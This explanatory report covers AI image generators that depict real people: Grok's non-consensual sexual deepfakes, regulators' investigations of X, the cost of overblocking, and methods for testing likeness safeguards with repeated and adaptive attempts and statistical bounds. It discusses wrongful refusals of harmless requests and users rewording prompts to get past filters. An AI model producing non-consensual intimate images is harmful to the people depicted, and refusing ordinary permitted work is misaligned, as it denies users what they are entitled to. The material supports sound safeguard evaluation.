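X could have kept its pledge without face recognition. If a user uploads what looks like a photograph of a person, the service can assume that the person is real and refuse every request to undress them. This rule would wrongly refuse a few people, such as a swimwear seller editing a catalogue, and would have refused the CBS reporter, who had consented. Those refusals are a minor drawback. OpenAI's figure of 0.52 per cent for sexual prompts suggests that filters can stop most such pictures.

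Other reports describe failures that had little to do with recognising faces. Reuters found that Grok produced sexualised pictures even when users stated that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A check on the wording could have caught those requests. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that the magazine Wired had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Some may predate the pledge, but a service that hosts its results can search for old violations and delete them.

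### Where the investigations stand

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Three days later it called X's pledge a "welcome development" but continued the investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. California's attorney general also opened an investigation in January. The European Commission opened one on 26 January, and Britain's data protection regulator did so on 3 February.

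Much of this work concerns how the pictures spread, because of the laws involved. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. Britain's Online Safety Act generally covers a chatbot's pictures only if users can share them with one another on the service, if the chatbot searches the internet to make them, or if they are pornographic, in which case the service must check users' ages. The Commission is likewise investigating Grok's integration into X, but not the separate app, under the Digital Services Act, which covers large platforms. The British data protection investigation is broader. It covers both X and xAI, and concerns whether they built adequate safeguards against harmful pictures made from personal data. The EU's new ban on intimate pictures without consent also applies directly to the makers of generators.

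In February and March, Ofcom planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. Unlike a journalist's single attempt, repeated tests like these could show how often a safeguard fails.

On 14 October 2026, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties concerning illegal content. X had fixed a separate problem that had let accounts without age checks reach pornography, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom made no finding on X's duties to children. It had not issued even a provisional decision on illegal content, but promised another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

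The Commission had also not ruled on whether X's safeguards were adequate when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December, almost eleven months after X's pledge. She argues that X should have considered Grok in the risk assessments that EU law requires, but none of X's three annual reports mentions the chatbot.

### The cost of blocking too much

A maker could avoid most of these failures by refusing every request that might involve a real person, but it would also refuse cartoonists, journalists and people who happen to look like someone famous. Suppose a filter estimates a probability p that a picture breaks the rules. Let M be the harm of showing a forbidden picture and B the harm of blocking an acceptable one. Blocking does less harm on average if

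p × M > (1 − p) × B

which is the same as p > B / (B + M). If the maker considers a missed sexual deepfake 999 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, it should block at any probability above 0.1 per cent. If it considers an unfair cartoon of a minister no worse than a wrongly blocked one, it should block only above 50 per cent. A single threshold for all pictures of real people will therefore be too lax for some and too strict for others.

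Small error rates can still mean many wrongful refusals, because most requests are harmless. If 1,000 out of a million requests sought sexual content with somebody's likeness, then at the rates OpenAI published for Sora 2, the filters would block 984 of the forbidden videos and miss 16. They would also block 2.4 per cent of the other 999,000, or about 24,000 harmless videos. The real number would probably be much lower, since test prompts tend to be closer to breaking the rules than ordinary requests. But even at a tenth of that rate, the filters would wrongly block about 2,400 videos, more than the 984 they blocked correctly.

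A maker can use style as a rough guide to tell satire from forgery, allowing an obvious caricature of a prime minister taking a bribe but blocking a photorealistic version. This rule would block some legitimate satire that depends on realism. It also works badly for private people, since a cartoon that humiliates a schoolgirl harms her even though nobody mistakes it for a photograph.

News and history raise similar problems. If a picture editor uploads a photograph of a wounded politician to brighten it, a filter may reasonably flag it because it shows a real person in a violent scene. OpenAI's pause on depictions of King prevented demeaning videos, but taken literally it also prevented a teacher from depicting him in a video about the civil rights movement. Bernice King said that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech". She may well be right, but a block on a person's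 likeness can't distinguish those videos from the teacher's.

An average error rate is misleading for lookalikes. If a face filter confuses a man with a listed actor, it will probably block most of his selfies, while other users never notice a problem. People from groups with high false match rates will also be wrongly blocked more often. A name filter can likewise block a family's birthday card for an uncle called Chris Evans. The maker could let people prove who they are, as Sora's consent feature did, but lookalikes would then have to hand over a record of their faces.

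Wrongful refusals are also easier for the people affected to notice than forbidden pictures that get through. A user who is refused sees it immediately and can appeal or use another tool, while someone depicted in a forbidden picture may learn of it only after it has spread, or never. This is a good reason to accept many wrongful refusals when filtering for sexual pictures and forged evidence. The reason is weaker for recognisable but harmless pictures of politicians, where a missed case does little damage and a refusal may suppress criticism.

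Makers publish little that helps outsiders judge how well they have struck this balance. OpenAI reported how often Sora 2 wrongly blocked requests, but its results for Images 2.5 don't include this rate, and its results for both models lack separate figures for satire, news and lookalikes. A maker could produce those figures by running caricatures of ministers, routine edits of news photographs and selfies of celebrity lookalikes through its filters and counting the refusals.

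## Testing a claim and stating what it shows

Anyone testing how often a generator depicts real people should decide what counts as a likeness before seeing the images, because deciding afterwards makes it possible to reach almost any result.

### Planning the test

The first step is to restate the promise as a requirement that a test could show is not met. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends rewriting a rule for users ("users are not allowed to...") as a requirement on the safeguards ("safeguards must prevent users from..."), and stating which users it covers. A ban on editing someone's picture without consent then becomes a requirement that the service refuse to edit a person's picture unless it has a record of their consent, whether the user tries once or keeps trying for an afternoon.

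The institute wrote its advice for misuse of the most capable AI models in general. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from a network of ten members including the United States and the European Union, covers automated tests of language models and excludes safeguard testing. Neither document deals with likeness, but the network recommends defining precisely what a test measures before running it and checking any automated grader against human judgments. Both recommendations apply directly to likeness tests.

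The next step is to choose whom to test. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) is a useful starting point. In March 2026, the Sony team tested 14 generators on 201 celebrities, fictional characters and logos, with nine prompts for each. The 46 celebrities included more and less famous people from Eastern and Western countries, but a small language model picked the names, and the researchers acknowledge that anyone it could list is probably not very obscure. A tester should add private volunteers, along with little-known performers and local politicians whose faces the generator seems to have learned. Each level of fame should include people of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups. If the promise depends on consent, the list should also include some people who have given consent, some who have refused it and some who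 have withdrawn it.

Private people should take part only if they agree to the test. For degrading edits, testers can upload AI-generated faces instead. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) used such faces to test two image models with requests to change a person's apparent ethnicity and sexual orientation. If a service treats every realistic face as a real person's, it should also refuse forbidden edits of AI-generated faces.

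The requests should cover all four routes to a real face. Hoag and colleagues tested only names and descriptions.

| Route | Requests | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Real names, plus made-up ones as a control | Results with photographs of the person named |
| Description | Roles and appearances that fit one person, plus some that fit nobody | Results with photographs of the person described |
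| Reference photograph | Uploads with and without recorded consent | Results with other photographs of the same person |
| Chance resemblance | Ordinary requests for invented people | Results with the training photographs, if the maker provides them |

The tester then chooses the judges and sets the match threshold, using photographs of people who are not in the test. *FaceKit* (2026), a toolkit for studying rare diseases, similarly sets its threshold using real photographs that the developers kept out of training. Alper and colleagues asked human raters whether they recognised the person before asking them to rate the resemblance. A tester who does the same can report results separately for judges who knew the face. The plan should also settle how many pictures each request will produce and how to count pictures without a face.

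The test plan also needs harmless requests, because a generator could avoid depicting real people by refusing everything. In the Sony test, Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused about half of all prompts and had one of the lowest rates of recognisable content. Every prompt targeted a protected subject, so the results don't show how often the model would refuse harmless requests.

Finally, outsiders should repeat the test with names that the maker has not seen. Otherwise the maker could add the tested people to its block list. NIST runs a programme that tests models on data withheld from their developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The names are harder to keep secret with a hosted service, because the maker receives every prompt. Testers should therefore use ordinary accounts and choose new people for each round.

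### What a clean result proves

Suppose a service fails on a share p of requests. The chance that n independent requests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 requests and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is just under 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one such test in 20 would produce no failures. Doctors use the same "rule of three" for complications they have not yet seen, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026).

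A failure rate of 0.1 per cent still means 1,000 failures a day for a service that makes a million images a day, if all its requests resemble those in the test. If only one request in a hundred does, the figure is 10 a day. Much lower rates soon become impractical to demonstrate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure, which is roughly the number of images OpenAI's tools produce in a week.

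A few failures raise the bound less than one might expect:

| Failures in 3,000 requests | Measured rate | 95 per cent upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% |

If the maker repairs the service after a failure, the count starts again with new requests, because repeating the old ones mainly shows that the maker fixed those particular cases.

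Testers may also check the results as they arrive and stop when they look good, which makes an ordinary bound too optimistic. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an upper bound on the chance that the next output will fail in a way nobody has seen yet, and it stays valid however often the tester checks. The classic estimate of that chance is the number of failure types seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials. If 3,000 requests reveal 12 types of failure, six of them only once, the estimate is 6/3,000, or 0.2 per cent. In its basic form, the new method assumes that test requests are a random sample of what users will ask for, so it suits casual use better than deliberate attempts to get past the filters.

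All these calculations assume independent trials, but 3,000 pictures of the same few people are not independent. Suppose a filter protects some people completely and others not at all. If a test of 100 people produces no likenesses, it shows only that fewer than about 3 per cent of similar people are unprotected, whether the tester made one picture per person or thirty. For any one of those people, 30 pictures without a likeness show that the chance of a likeness is below about 10 per cent per picture.

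NIST's *New Report*, which introduced a statistical guide in February 2026, makes a related distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. A claim about the wider range needs larger error bars, because a different set of questions might have given a different result. In likeness tests, more pictures per person make the result more precise for the people tested, but a claim about everyone like them requires testing more people.

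### From one attempt to a hundred

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of getting past a filter, a user who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one likeness (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Another filter could have the same average failure rate because it never protects one person in a hundred and always protects the rest. A user who wants a picture of a randomly chosen person would then have a 1 per cent chance of getting one, however many attempts they made. A test with one attempt per person can't distinguish between these two filters, so the tester has to repeat requests for each person.

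Repeating prompts reveals failures that a quick test misses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four language models on about 90 risky prompts, first three times each and then 100 times each. For every model, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the longer test. Datta and colleagues also found inconsistency in an image model. They made each request up to five times, and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini sometimes refused and sometimes complied with the same request. It refused requests to make someone look Asian or Hispanic more often than requests to make someone look Black or White. Google's model almost never refused, so its results were much more consistent.

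Real users also learn from refusals. If someone starts with a 1 per cent chance of success and gains one percentage point with each attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 43 per cent, compared with less than 10 per cent without any improvement. A fixed list of prompts can't measure this improvement. In the Sony test, one service refused 39 per cent of celebrity prompts in one style of description and 4 per cent in another, which suggests how much a user might gain by rewording. Drawing on experiments with AI agents, NIST advises evaluators to adapt their attacks and count repeated attempts.

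A tester can measure determined use by giving skilled people a limit, such as two hours or 100 requests per target, and counting the targets whose likeness they obtain, rather than the pictures. A hosted service may suspend an account before they reach the limit. Suspension is part of the safeguard, so the tester should record when it happened and whether the same user could continue with another account.

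### When the judge makes mistakes

Even a low error rate in an automated judge matters when real failures are rare. Suppose a tester generates 100,000 images, of which 0.1 per cent are likenesses, and the judge flags every likeness but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other images. It would flag 1,099 images, of which only 100 are likenesses.

| | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Likenesses | 100 | 100 |
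| Other images | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,099 |

Only 9 per cent of the flags are correct, and the apparent failure rate is 1.1 per cent, eleven times the true one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of likenesses that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of other images that it does not flag. Here the calculation is (0.01099 + 0.99 − 1) / (1 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001, which gives the true rate of 0.1 per cent.

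In practice the tester must estimate both error rates from images that people have labelled. If the 1 per cent false alarm rate came from 1,000 labelled images, the 95 per cent interval that Lee and colleagues recommend for the corrected rate would run from zero to about 0.65 per cent. The correction removes the bias but leaves far too much uncertainty to measure a rate of 0.1 per cent.

When failures are rare, it is better to have people check all 1,099 flagged images, which would take a few people about a day. This removes false alarms but doesn't find likenesses that the judge missed. Checking a random sample of unflagged images helps little. Even if people check 3,000 and find no likeness, the rest could still include almost 100, as many as the judge found. A more efficient check is to give the judge several hundred known likenesses, mixed in with the other images and in the styles and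 poses that the generator produces, and count how many it misses.

The Sony test shows how badly an automated judge can perform. Its judge, a vision-language model, correctly classified 67.7 per cent of 14,809 labelled pictures. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 71.3 per cent. Together with the number of pictures that showed the intended subject, these figures imply that the judge flagged about 86 per cent of those pictures and about 48 per cent of the rest. Some flags in the second group may have been correct, because the judge could flag any celebrity, character or logo, while the labels recorded only whether a picture showed the intended subject.

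For most of the 14 generators, between 30 and 45 per cent of prompts led to a flagged image. With a false alarm rate of 48 per cent, the correction would make even a flagged share of 45 per cent negative. The judge evidently made different errors on the test images than on the labelled ones. A tester should therefore measure a judge's errors on images from the generator under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns against applying one set of error rates to several systems without justification, because a judge that is less accurate on one generator's style can make that generator look safer or more dangerous than it is.

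### A statement that others can check

In January 2026 NIST published a draft guide to automated tests of language models, which it described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and not extending claims beyond what the test covered. For an invented image service, a statement that followed this advice might read:

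> From 2 to 20 November 2026, an independent laboratory tested version 4.1 of the hosted service through ordinary paid accounts, with the usual filters on. The test covered 300 adults: 100 internationally famous people, 100 little-known performers and local politicians, and 100 private volunteers. None had given the service permission to depict them. Testers named or described the public figures and uploaded photographs of the volunteers. With ten ordinary requests per person and no rewording after a refusal, the service produced a likeness of 6 of the 300 people (2 per cent; 95 per cent upper bound 3.9 per cent). Skilled testers who could make up to 100 requests per person obtained a likeness of 9 out of 60 people (15 per cent; upper bound 25 per cent). The service refused 24 of 600 harmless requests (4 per cent; upper bound 5.6 per cent). A picture counted as a likeness if at least two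 of three people who knew the subject's face identified the subject without being told whom to look for. Software chose which pictures they saw. It missed 4 of 400 known likenesses, and the upper bounds do not account for such misses. The results do not cover video, children or chance resemblance. They apply until the maker changes the model or its filters, or until 20 May 2027, whichever comes first.

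The laboratory should also report results for each group separately. If all six people in the ordinary test were private volunteers, the failure rate for volunteers would be 6 per cent, with an upper bound of about 11 per cent, and the overall rate of 2 per cent would be misleading.

If a maker says only "no real people", a buyer has nothing comparable to check. That claim sounds stronger than the statement above, even though the maker may have done no testing.

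OpenAI's results for Images 2.5 fall between the two. OpenAI says the results apply to a fixed set of adversarial prompts and to the model and safeguards tested, and warns that the automated labels may contain errors. But it doesn't publish the judge's error rates, the number of prompts in each category or an upper bound for any failure rate, so readers can't tell how far the true rate might be from the published one, even for those prompts.

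### Retests and complaints

A test result describes one configuration at one time. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes that evaluators record which components each piece of evidence depends on and give it an expiry date, so that a change invalidates only the evidence it affects. Nobody has yet tested this proposal in practice, but it fits image services well. A new generator requires a full retest. A new prompt filter affects the results for every request that contains words, including edits of uploaded photographs, but the tester can keep the measurements of the judge's errors. If the maker erases another person from the model, the tester should check that person, people with similar faces or names, and a sample of those erased earlier.

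Hosted services can also change without notice. A tester can watch for this by running a few hundred requests every week. If the failure rate rises from near zero to 1 per cent, 300 independent requests have a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one failure. Even if nothing seems to have changed, the tester should repeat the determined-user test before the expiry date, because users share ways to get past filters.

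Complaints reveal failures that no planned test would find. The dental nurse in Chile, for example, was not on any test list. People should therefore be able to complain without an account, and to start by sending a link to the picture rather than a set of photographs. Srivastava suggests turning incidents into new test cases and reconsidering any evidence that they contradict. If the nurse's complaint proves justified, the maker can search its other results for her face, with her permission, and test whether similar requests produce it again.

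The number of complaints is a poor measure of how many likenesses a generator produces. If one affected person in 50 finds the picture and reports it, 20 justified complaints represent about 1,000 affected people, but nobody knows the real proportion. A fall in complaints may only mean that the complaint form has become harder to find. The maker can test the complaint process by asking volunteers to report known likenesses and measuring how many reports lead to removal, and how quickly.
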